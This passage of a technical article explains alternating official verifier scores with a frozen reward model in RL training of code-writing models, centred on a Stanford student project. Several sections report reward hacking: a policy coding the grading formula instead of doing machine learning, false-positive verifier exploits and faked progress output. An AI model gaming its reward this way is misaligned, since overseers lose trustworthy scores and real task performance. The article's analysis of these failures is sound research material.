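# Alternating official verifier scores with a frozen reward model in reinforcement learning

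## Official verifiers, reward models and the idea of alternating them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model's attempts are texts, often computer programs, and the score can come from an official verifier, the program whose output defines success on the task. Some official verifiers are slow. If the task is to write code that trains a machine-learning model for a competition, the trainer has to run that code to completion and grade its predictions on held-out data to get one score, and a training run needs thousands of scores. One proposed remedy is to alternate between verifier phases, in which the reward comes from the official verifier, and reward-model phases, in which it comes from a reward model. A reward model is a learned model that predicts how good an output is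 without running the verifier.

The alternating design is known chiefly from one student report, written for a Stanford course in 2026. The student named the method RM-GRPO but never completed a training run with it, so the report doesn't show whether alternation works. Most of the evidence comes from related systems that use the same underlying methods but combine verifier and reward model scores in other ways.

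### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it produces a rollout, one complete attempt at the task, by picking tokens (words or parts of words) one after another, each with some probability. In a policy-gradient step, the trainer computes a small change to the model's parameters that would make a given rollout more likely, then multiplies that change by a number for how good the rollout was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, explains that a positive number makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation is the same wherever the number comes from, so a trainer can switch reward sources in the middle of a run.

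The raw score makes a poor multiplier. A 0.7 could be a triumph on a hard prompt or a fumble on an easy one, to borrow an example from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would normally earn on that prompt, and call the result the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline, usually one about as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

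$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts of a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth rollouts and lowers it for the other two. Clipping usually stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has moved by about 20 per cent, and many trainers also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

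If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that all rollouts would score the same in 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates. They also prove that for right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ successes in a group of $G$ rollouts, the update is the contrast between successful and failed rollouts multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest when half the rollouts succeed.

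Some trainers leave out the division by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, so a variant called Dr. GRPO drops it. Lambert points out that dropping it weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one or two rollouts are correct.

The division also means that a reward model does not have to predict official scores in official units, provided that one source scores the whole group. Four competition entries that score 0.62, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.64 get advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and entries that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 get exactly the same advantages. The formula discards the zero point and the scale, and keeps only the order and relative spacing inside the group. The drawback is that tiny differences in score can produce a full-sized update that may be pure noise. This can happen when the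 policy writes four nearly identical programs and a reward model gives them minutely different scores, whereas an official verifier that gives all four the same score produces no update.

GRPO also assumes that rollouts are on-policy, meaning the current policy generated them, not people or other models. A small lag between generating rollouts and updating on them is tolerable, and clipping is partly meant to limit its effect. Verma warns that a large lag breaks the formula's assumptions, and the training loss doesn't show the problem. The distinction also matters for reward models, because a reward model trained on human-written solutions will have to judge on-policy ones.

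### Two sources of reward

A verifier computes its score from the task's own definition. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, and the verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, the verifier can run unit tests, which call the program with known inputs and check the outputs. A competition grader returns a graded score rather than pass or fail. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert, who took part in the work that coined the term, recalls that the name was originally going to refer to "ground truth" rewards. The two ideas differ slightly, since many tasks have a workable check but no single right answer to compare with.

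"Official" here means that the program defines the score, though the program can still be wrong. A verifier can reject a correct output (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the answers that a rule-based maths checker marked wrong were correct, and notation often caused the error. Unit tests tend to produce false positives instead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an automated attack that, for 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. The survey's main conclusion is that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the policy can find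 and reproduce an error. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while a false positive that the policy can trigger at will can halt progress or wreck the policy.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) notes that a faulty verifier's reward is itself a proxy, and that training optimizes the proxy. An official verifier differs from a reward model in its authority. When the two disagree about a rollout, the official score stands, even if a careful human reader would side with the reward model. Alternating the two does not protect against faults in the official verifier, because the verifier phases train the policy directly on those faults.

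A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an output. The usual training data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people do the marking. Where an official verifier exists, its scores can decide which output is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two numbers into a probability that the chosen output $y_c$ beats the rejected output $y_r$:

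$$P(y_c > y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the better output one point higher, the predicted probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If it scores the better output one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Lambert stresses that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The pair also doesn't record the margin, so a program that won by 0.63 to 0.62 gets the same kind of label as one that won by 0.90 to 0.50.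 Where the official outcome is pass or fail, developers can instead train the model on single outputs labelled right or wrong, so that it predicts the probability of success.

A reward model takes little compute because it reads the code without running it, but this also means it can misjudge whether the code works. It was also trained on a limited set of outputs, while the policy's outputs keep changing. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker, working without a reference answer, rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17 per cent once the model writing them was stronger.

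Training moves a policy toward outputs that the reward model scores less reliably, and each update also raises the probability of whatever scored well, including outputs the reward model overrated. Exploitation is a rise in the reward model's score without a matching rise in the score from the official verifier or a stronger judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking slightly more narrowly, as a rise in the trained reward while the true objective falls. Exploitation also includes cases where the official score stays flat while the reward model's score rises, which wastes training time.

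### The alternating schedule

In bare outline the idea runs as follows.

1. Train the policy on official scores for a number of steps, and keep the scored rollouts.
2. Fit the reward model to those rollouts, using the official scores to decide which output in each pair is better.
3. Test the reward model on scored rollouts left out of the fitting.
4. If it passes, freeze it, so that it receives no updates while the policy trains against it.
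5. Train the policy on the frozen model's scores for a while.
6. Return to official scores, and use the new rollouts to repeat the process.

Part of this idea was already in GRPO. Shao and colleagues took their rewards from a reward model and warned that an old reward model may become inadequate for the current policy. Their iterative version of GRPO keeps training the reward model on the policy's latest samples, with 10 per cent of older data mixed in. The alternating schedule adds phases in which the policy trains on official scores, so the verifier both corrects the policy and supplies fresh data for the reward model.

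Freezing the reward model ensures that the model that passed the test in step 3 is the one used in step 5. But the test used rollouts from the policy as it stood before the reward-model phase began, and the policy changes with every update. A good test result therefore applies to the start of the phase and becomes weaker evidence as the phase goes on.

How long the phase should last depends on two pressures that pull in opposite directions. The first is the cost of scoring. In ordinary RLVR, by Verma's account, generating the rollouts is by far the slowest stage and scoring them is usually cheap, so there would be little to save. Alternation is meant for tasks where scoring is a large part of the bill. If a share $f$ of the steps uses official scores at cost $c_v$ per rollout, and the rest uses a reward model at cost $c_m$, the average scoring cost per rollout is

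$$f\,c_v + (1-f)\,c_m$$

Alternation saves a lot of scoring time only when the reward-model phases are much longer than the official-score phases. If an official score took 60 seconds and a predicted one took one second (invented figures), splitting the steps evenly would reduce the average time per score to 30.5 seconds, and using official scores on one step in ten would reduce it to 6.9 seconds. These averages exclude any extra official scores used to fit and test the reward model, and generating rollouts would take as long as before.

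The risk of exploitation argues for short intervals between official scores. An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, gives a rough idea of how short. It alternated a trusted verifier with one containing a planted, exploitable fault. Where the fault alone would have caused a permanent plateau, trusted scores every ten steps reduced it to a delay. Where the fault would have made performance collapse, preventing the collapse required trusted scores every two steps, and the policy still kept producing the output that triggered the false reward. A planted fault may well be easier to exploit than the errors of a decent reward model, so these intervals should not be adopted unchanged. Still, a schedule that needs official scores every two steps can avoid at most half of the official scoring, which is a modest benefit for the added complexity.

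### Two senses of calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature. In the Stanford report, it means retraining the reward model on officially scored on-policy rollouts, which is roughly step 2 above. In statistics, it means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a reward model is calibrated in the statistical sense, then among all pairs where it gives the first output a 70 per cent chance of being better, the first output should win about 70 times in 100.

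Ranking accuracy and calibration do not guarantee each other. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten keeps the order of every pair, but it turns a one-point difference, which meant a 73 per cent chance, into a ten-point difference, which means more than 99.99 per cent. If the old probabilities were right, the new ones are badly overconfident. GRPO with the division by the standard deviation would compute the same advantages as before, so the overconfidence would not show up in training. A reward model that gives every output the same score assigns 50 per cent to every pair. With the pairs in random order, that is perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, but it is useless as a reward because it does not distinguish between the outputs in a group. The Stanford author uses "calibrated" to refer to the reward model's retraining, and the supporting figures measure how well the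 model ranks rollouts, not whether its probabilities are right.

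## The Stanford project: training on official scores, and what scoring costs

The Stanford project extends an earlier system that trained a small language model to enter machine-learning competitions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, separately on each of 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from 75 Kaggle competitions. Each rollout was a short plan followed by a Python script that had to load the competition's data, fit a model and write a file of predictions. The trainer ran the script, and the competition grader scored the predictions. Training took one to three days per task on eight GPUs. After training, the best of the small model's 128 rollouts outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model that searched for solutions without further training,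 by 22 per cent on average.

Yang and colleagues faced two difficulties that the Stanford project inherited. Scripts take very different lengths of time to run, and most early scripts don't finish.

### Slow scripts and broken scripts

A trainer that waits for the slowest script leaves most of its machines idle. The trainer that Yang and colleagues built therefore starts more scripts than it needs and updates the policy once enough of them have finished, so fast scripts turn up in the updates more often than the policy actually chose them. A toy case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the policy $\pi$ chooses between two programs, $x$ and $y$, which take $\Delta t_x$ and $\Delta t_y$ seconds to run. In a training period of length $T$ the trainer collects roughly

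$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}, \qquad n_y \approx \frac{\pi(y)\,T}{\Delta t_y}$$

finished copies of each. Every finished copy of $x$ changes the policy by the advantage $\hat{A}_x$ times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$, the parameter change that makes $x$ more likely. The total contribution of $x$ is then

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,\hat{A}_x$$

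If the policy picks the two programs equally often, and $x$ takes one second while $y$ takes 100, the trainer receives results for $x$ a hundred times as often, and the policy can come to favor $x$ even if $y$ scores better. Multiplying each update by the program's running time cancels the $\Delta t_x$ in the denominator, so each program counts in proportion to its probability and its advantage. Yang and colleagues call this a duration-aware gradient. In practice, they also divide the running time by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

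The derivation assumes that a program's probability determines its share of the machines' time, which does not always hold. A worker that draws one program after another, and lets each finish, would complete $x$ and $y$ in proportion to their probabilities, so there would be no bias to correct. The bias arises when the trainer stops waiting before every program has finished, and multiplying by running time corrects it only roughly. In a trainer that waits for every rollout in a group, the same multiplication would give slow programs too much weight. The Stanford report describes no such weighting in its method.

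The evidence for the correction is mixed. On random-acts-of-pizza, the task that the Stanford student later chose, training without the correction drove the average running time below one second, and the policy settled on a simple linear classifier that scored 0.64. With the full method, the policy found a solution that took 115 seconds and scored 0.66. But the full method also asked the model to revise an earlier solution in half of the prompts. When every prompt asked for a solution from scratch, the best score averaged 0.643, so revision seems to account for most of the gain on this task. Average running times also tended to fall during training even with the correction.

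Broken scripts are a problem because the grader gives the same score to a script that crashes on its first line as to one that fails while saving its predictions. On one task, picking out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, a policy trained on grader scores alone stopped using machine learning. It coded the grading formula directly and searched the test text for the best-matching phrase. To give partial credit, Yang and colleagues had a second, frozen copy of the original language model insert print statements into each script, such as a line reporting that the data had loaded. The trainer then searched the script's output for those lines. A complete failure earned −10, each line found added 0.1, and a valid submission earned its actual score, generally between −1 and 1. The copy that inserts the lines has to be separate from the policy because a policy that wrote its own progress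 messages could learn to print them without doing the work. Even with a separate copy, the policy could presumably print the same words itself, but it would gain at most 0.7 points and still score far below any valid submission.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, measured how much partial credit of this kind can help. Their policy writes a program together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. One version of the reward was simply pass or fail. The other gave credit for the fraction of the necessary proof steps that held, with a bonus for a complete proof. Under otherwise identical settings, the policy solved 71.0 per cent of unseen tasks when trained on pass or fail and 93.5 per cent when trained with partial credit. They attribute the difference to groups in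 which every rollout fails, because partial credit can still rank the failures. The benefit depends on the task, and the gap shrank to 1.5 points when the policy only had to supply the proof for a program that already worked.

### From two valid submissions in 128 to all of them

The Stanford student kept this reward but trained with GRPO instead of PPO. The report is undated except for a footer that gives 2025, but it cites work from 2026, so it is probably from that year. It covers one competition, random-acts-of-pizza, in which entrants predict whether a Reddit post asking strangers for a free pizza will succeed. The data include the text of each request and facts about the requester, such as account age.

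Entrants submit a probability for each request, and the grader computes the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful request got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and giving every request the same probability scores 0.5. (The student's comparison table labels the metric "accuracy", which is a different quantity.) The reward for a rollout was

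$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the submission is valid and receives an official score } s \\ -10 + 0.1\,m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $m$ counts the steps that the script got through: importing packages, loading data, defining a model, training it, predicting and writing a submission.

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes, so the student first looked for a small model that occasionally succeeded. Of four candidates with up to about four billion parameters, Phi-4-mini did best on the pizza task, with 42 valid submissions in 1,024 attempts, but it produced none in 128 attempts at a second competition, on plant diseases. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced 8 in 1,024 on pizza and 3 in 128 on plants. The student chose it as the policy because it was the only model to succeed on both. In a smaller trial on the pizza task, it produced 2 valid submissions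 in 128 attempts. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts has about an 88 per cent chance of containing no valid submission, so most groups would have provided no training signal without the $0.1\,m$ term.

The student then fine-tuned the model on example solutions and ran GRPO for 100 steps of 128 rollouts each. At step 100, all 128 training rollouts and all 16 validation rollouts were valid, and the validation score was 0.62898. The report doesn't say how often the fine-tuned model succeeded before GRPO began, so it is hard to tell how much each stage contributed. Over the whole run, 11,595 of 12,800 rollouts were valid. The 1,205 failures amount to fewer than ten steps' worth of rollouts, so either the policy became reliable early in GRPO or fine-tuning had already made it largely reliable.

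However, the policy converged on one template, which turns each request into TF-IDF features (word counts weighted toward words that are rare across the data) and feeds them to logistic regression, a basic linear classifier. The example scripts from step 100 all scored 0.6289815.

Part of the reason may be how GRPO normalizes this reward within a group. Suppose seven of eight scripts are valid and score about 0.63, and one fails with a reward of −9.5. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 3.35, so the failed script gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each valid script about +0.38. If one of the valid scripts had scored 0.66, a real improvement on this task, its advantage would rise by only about 0.01. As long as groups contain failures, nearly all of the learning signal is about avoiding failure. Once the failures are gone, small differences in score have a large effect on the advantages,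 but by then the policy may be writing the same script every time, in which case the scores are equal and provide no learning signal.

The student compared the result of 0.63 with the 0.66 that Yang and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.66 is the best of 128 rollouts, averaged over three runs, using the revision prompt. The corresponding best-of-128 score from scratch was 0.643. The Stanford run therefore came closer to the earlier work than the table suggests.

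The student tried replay, which adds stored rollouts from earlier steps to the current update, to get past the plateau and to keep rare successes from disappearing early in training. Replay provides more frequent examples of success but departs from GRPO's assumption that rollouts are on-policy. The original recipe replays any valid submission, which on the pizza task included scripts that gave every request the same probability and scored exactly 0.5. Such a script has a very large advantage among failures scored −9 or −10, so replaying it trains the policy to make constant predictions.

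A run that replayed rollouts from the previous step, including those scoring exactly 0.5, ended at 0.567. When the rule admitted only scores strictly above 0.5, the same kind of replay reached 0.630, and a variant that sampled the stored rollouts uniformly reached 0.629. Admitting the constant predictions probably hurt, but the evidence is weak. The run logs did not record which rule each run used, so the student worked it out afterwards from the code. The results table also lists one step for the 0.567 run and 100 for the 0.630 run, although the text describes the 0.567 run as converged. Neither of the better runs clearly improved on the main run, in which the policy reached 0.629.

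### What a score costs

Official scoring takes longer as the policy improves. A script that crashes while loading data takes almost no time to score, but a valid one has to train a model and make predictions. The student measured the increase in a separate diagnostic run with Phi. Over roughly 45 training steps, the share of valid submissions rose from 3.1 to 91.4 per cent, and the mean running time rose from 2.66 to 64.33 seconds per rollout.

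These numbers are consistent with a valid Phi script taking about 70 seconds and a failed one almost no time. The average time would then be about 2 seconds at 3.1 per cent validity and about 64 seconds at 91.4 per cent. The increase could therefore come entirely from more scripts running to the end, without the scripts becoming any slower.

The student meant to use a reward model to train the Qwen policy, which took much less time to score than Phi. At step 100, when every submission was valid, the Qwen policy averaged 7.70 seconds per rollout. A step of 128 rollouts therefore took about 16 minutes of machine time, against 2.3 hours for Phi at its peak, and in both cases the trainer can spread the work over many machines. The time needed for an official score on this task depends heavily on the kind of script the policy has converged on. A policy that produced the earlier work's solution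 with a score of 0.66, which takes 115 seconds, would have taken about 15 times as long to score as the Qwen policy.

### The most a reward model can save

Scoring is only one part of a training step, which also includes generating the rollouts and updating the policy. Let $f$ be the share of the step's time that goes on official scoring, $p$ the share of that scoring which a reward model takes over, and $c$ the reward model's cost relative to the official verifier's. (In the earlier formula for average scoring cost, $f$ stood for the share of steps with official scores, which corresponds to $1-p$ here.) If a step used to take one unit of time, it now takes

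$$(1-f) + f(1-p) + f\,p\,c = 1 - p f (1-c)$$

and the speed-up is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 - p\,f\,(1-c)}$$

Even a reward model that took no time to run and replaced every official score could not speed up training by more than a factor of $1/(1-f)$. If scoring takes a tenth of the time, the limit is an 11 per cent speed-up, and training can double in speed only if scoring takes at least half of the time. More realistically, if scoring takes half of the time and 90 per cent of it is replaced by a reward model that runs in a twentieth of the time, training is about 1.75 times as fast. If the reward model takes longer than official scoring ($c$ above 1), the replacement slows training down. Like the earlier averages, the formula does not account for preparing the reward model. It also assumes that scoring and generation do not overlap, so a trainer that scores some rollouts while it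 generates others has less to gain.

The Stanford report doesn't give the time spent on generation and updating, so $f$ is unknown for its runs. Suppose they took 60 seconds per step (an invented figure) and all the scripts ran in parallel. If we ignore the wait for the slowest script, scoring would take up about 11 per cent of a step for the Qwen policy and 52 per cent for Phi. A reward model could then speed up training by a factor of at most about 1.13 for Qwen and 2.07 for Phi. The case for alternation in this project therefore depends largely on a running time measured on a different model.

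*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the timings that are missing here, though for coding agents, which repair bugs in existing software over many steps. The usual verifier for such agents runs a project's unit tests in an environment set up for that project. Dockerless is a learned verifier that runs no tests. It writes two to four questions about a proposed fix, sends sub-agents to search the project's files for answers, compares the fix with a known correct one, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

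Generating a rollout took 2,308 seconds on average across 7,680 rollouts. Computing the reward took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on whether it came from Dockerless, a simpler learned verifier or the tests themselves. Dockerless was the slowest, at 7.2 per cent of the total time per rollout. The paper's text gives no separate figure for the tests, but if they took close to 180 seconds, eliminating scoring time would speed up training by less than 8 per cent, and if they took 41 seconds, by less than 2 per cent. Dockerless takes longer than the tests, so $c$ is greater than 1, and switching from the tests to Dockerless makes each rollout up to 6 per cent slower.

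Dockerless removes the need to build a test environment for every project. Automated tools can build one for only some projects, and private or old code often makes it impossible. Its rewards also did nearly as well as test results. On three versions of the SWE-bench bug-fixing benchmark, the policy trained with Dockerless solved 62.0, 50.0 and 35.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 62.4, 51.3 and 35.7 per cent for the policy trained on test results. Both started from a model that already solved 60.6, 47.7 and 35.3 per cent, so neither reward produced much improvement, and Dockerless produced none on the third benchmark. The test-based policy also had the advantage of working inside the full environments during training, so the small gap between the two may not be due to the reward alone.

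Machine-learning competitions look more promising for a reward model, since their scripts can run for minutes. But the time saved depends on whether the policy uses script output during a rollout. In the Stanford project, each rollout was a single script, so running it served only to produce a reward. Many competition agents write a script, read its errors and results, and try again. A reward model can replace the final score in such a rollout, but not the earlier runs, because the policy needs their output to decide what to do next.

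### Making official scores cheaper

Shrinking the task speeds up every run, including those in the middle of a rollout, and needs no reward model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that running times in this field depend mostly on dataset size. Their seed tasks, 60 competitions from MLE-bench, average about four million samples each. The team, at Meta, had language models invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 samples instead of deleting most of the data from existing ones. Deleting data would change the test sets, which would make the original leaderboard scores meaningless, and would add no variety.

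One model extracts the abstract structure of a seed task, moves it to a new subject, and invents a noisy hidden rule that links the data to the right answers. For example, a task about classifying animal photos might become one about damaged roads, where the severity of the damage depends on the proportion of edge pixels in the image. A second model writes the code that generates the data and runs several baseline methods on them. The baseline results set thresholds that are used in place of Kaggle's medals. A third model writes the grader, and a fourth writes the task description. An automatic check discards any task whose thresholds are in the wrong order. The 60 seeds yielded 848 training tasks, and the average running time of a script fell from 196.17 to 14.31 seconds.

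Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on these tasks with GRPO, allowing up to 20 turns per rollout. The reward was 0.3 for a valid submission, with further amounts for reaching the median and each medal threshold, and 0.1 for correct formatting. They then tested the models on 22 real competitions. The share of competitions in which a model won a medal rose from 13.6 to 22.7 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 18.2 to 22.7 per cent for the 14-billion one, and from 13.6 to 27.3 per cent for the 30-billion one. These gains of two, one and three medals are encouraging, but chance could explain much of them. The improvement also depended on the scaffold, the software that runs the agent and feeds results back to it. With a different scaffold, AIDE, the 30-billion model won no more medals than before training.

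Each generated grader is the official verifier for its own task, so the risk now comes from differences between tasks. The methods that work best on 150 samples are often not the ones that work best on four million, and training a policy only on tiny datasets provides no information about that difference.

It is also possible to leave the tasks as they are and charge the policy for the time that its scripts take. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train the policy to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time. From past attempts they estimate $\hat\rho$, the reward per second that a policy choosing the best-looking options would earn, and then give each script the relative reward

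$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

where $r$ is its official score and $\delta$ its running time. With $\hat\rho$ at 0.001 per second (an invented figure), a script that scores 0.66 in 115 seconds would get 0.545, and one that scores 0.64 in one second would get 0.639. The faster script wins, which is close to the opposite of what duration-aware gradients are for. Those are meant to stop the trainer from favouring fast scripts by accident, whereas this method favours them on purpose when the extra time buys too little.

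Penalizing time could encourage scripts that crash immediately, since they use almost no time. If a failure simply earned zero, crashing could earn more than a genuine attempt whose time penalty exceeded its score. Tian and Yang therefore give every failure the time penalty for the full time limit, plus a further penalty of −10.

The Stanford researchers compared the method with ordinary training on the same 22 competitions, using Qwen3.5-4B. With the same time budget, the new method scored 19.2 per cent better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In a competition to identify who wrote horror stories, ordinary training produced a script that fitted 1,200 boosted decision trees in 13 seconds and had a log loss of 0.727 (lower is better). The new method produced a logistic regression that took 5 seconds and reached 0.469. The researchers also tried the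 NanoGPT speedrun, which aims to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. At the end of the time budget, the new method improved on ordinary training by 85.7 per cent, measured by how far the loss had fallen below that target.

Such a penalty on running time makes official scoring faster by changing the policy's objective. That suits applications where running time matters, but on a Kaggle leaderboard a slow script that scores 0.66 still beats a fast one that scores 0.64. The penalty would also have done little to help the Stanford policy, which had already found a fast template and needed an incentive to move away from it.

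## Tests for a reward model before it is used: the Stanford calibration, SWE-RM and ForeCritic

A reward model can substitute for the official verifier only if it ranks the policy's own scripts in roughly the same order. The Stanford student checked this before attempting any alternation, using four measures of how closely the two rankings agreed. The results depended heavily on whose scripts the model ranked.

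### Measuring agreement

Suppose five scripts have the following scores (all invented).

| Script | Official score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the official order. Five scripts make ten pairs, but C and D have the same official score, which leaves nine. The reward model puts A and B in the wrong order, and also D and E, so its pair accuracy is 7 out of 9, or 78 per cent. Random guessing would average 50 per cent.

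Kendall's tau-b takes the number of correctly ordered pairs, $n_+$, subtracts the number of wrongly ordered ones, $n_-$, and divides by a total that allows for ties. With $N$ pairs in all, $t_1$ of them tied in the official scores and $t_2$ tied in the reward model's, it is

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{(N-t_1)(N-t_2)}} = \frac{7-2}{\sqrt{9 \times 10}} \approx 0.53$$

A tau-b of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, tau-b is twice the pair accuracy, minus one.

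Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Tied scripts share the average rank, so C and D both get 3.5. The result here is 0.72. One large misplacement lowers the correlation more than several small ones.

Top-10% overlap is the share of the official top tenth that also appears in the reward model's top tenth. Five scripts are too few for a top tenth, so we use the top fifth, which is one script. The official scores rank A first and the reward model ranks B first, so the overlap is 0. If we use the top two scripts instead, both lists contain A and B and the overlap rises to 1, which shows that the measure is very coarse when the top group is small.

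### What the Stanford tests found

The student first trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of scored Kaggle solutions to the same competition. The model correctly ordered 62.9 per cent of 3,714 held-out pairs and 62.8 per cent of a second set of 2,437. In the first set, its accuracy was 72.3 per cent on easy pairs, 57.9 on medium and 55.4 on hard. The report doesn't define these levels, but the hard pairs are presumably those with close scores.

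On the Qwen policy's own rollouts, the same model was barely better than guessing. The student then retrained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The retraining used 512 pairs of officially scored on-policy rollouts, rank 8 (the size of the added matrices), a scaling factor of 16, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 200 steps. Another 512 on-policy pairs served as the test set.

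| On-policy test | Before refresh | After refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 52.1% | 69.3% |
| Spearman correlation | −0.058 | 0.562 |
| Kendall's tau-b | −0.037 | 0.385 |
| Top-10% overlap | 0 | 0.571 |

The student attributes the poor transfer to the policy's rollouts, many of which are near-duplicates or variants of one template, with small differences in score. Pairs of these rollouts resemble the hard Kaggle pairs, on which the model scored only 55.4 per cent. Much of the drop may therefore come from closer scores rather than the change of author.

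The measures in the right-hand column are not independent pieces of evidence. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove that if official and predicted scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the pair accuracy $p$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

If scores were normally distributed, a pair accuracy of 69.3 per cent would correspond to a correlation of 0.57, almost exactly what the student measured. Real scores are not normally distributed, but the match suggests that the first three rows mostly repeat one finding.

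### How much 512 pairs can show

If the pairs were independent, the standard error of a pair accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for 52.1 per cent on 512 pairs is 2.2 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 48 to 56 per cent. This includes 50 per cent, so the unrefreshed model is indistinguishable from guessing. For 69.3 per cent, the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval is about 65 to 73 per cent.

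But pairs that share a script are not independent. If the reward model overrates one bad script, it will probably get most of the pairs containing that script wrong. Only 33 scripts are needed to make 512 different pairs, and the report doesn't give the number the student used. The reported top-10% overlap, 0.5714, is four sevenths, so the top tenth must have held seven scripts or a multiple of seven. If it held seven, the test used about 70 scripts, each appearing in about 15 pairs.

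With 70 scripts, the standard error for a model with no skill would be about 4.5 points, twice the simple estimate. The refreshed model would still be well above chance. But the zero overlap before the refresh would mean very little, because a random ranking of 70 scripts misses all of the top seven nearly half the time.

How the student split the data is a bigger concern. The student built pairs from a pool of scored rollouts and then split the pairs into training and test sets, so the same script can appear in both. A model that has learned from one pair that a script is good will more easily rank that script's other pairs. Because both sets come from the same rollouts, the test also doesn't measure how well the model ranks what the policy writes after further training, as a reward-model phase requires.

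It is also unclear what the refreshed model learned. If the pool contained constant predictions, the model could have gained a lot of accuracy by distinguishing them from the usual template, which the policy had already learned to do from official scores. A breakdown by score difference, like the one for Kaggle pairs, would show whether this happened.

### How good is good enough

The Stanford report requires "good on-policy calibration" before a reward-model phase but sets no threshold, and the acceptance checks for its alternating pipeline did not test ranking. Theory supplies a minimum for right-or-wrong rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a verifier that makes random errors, and finds that the outcome depends on

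$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

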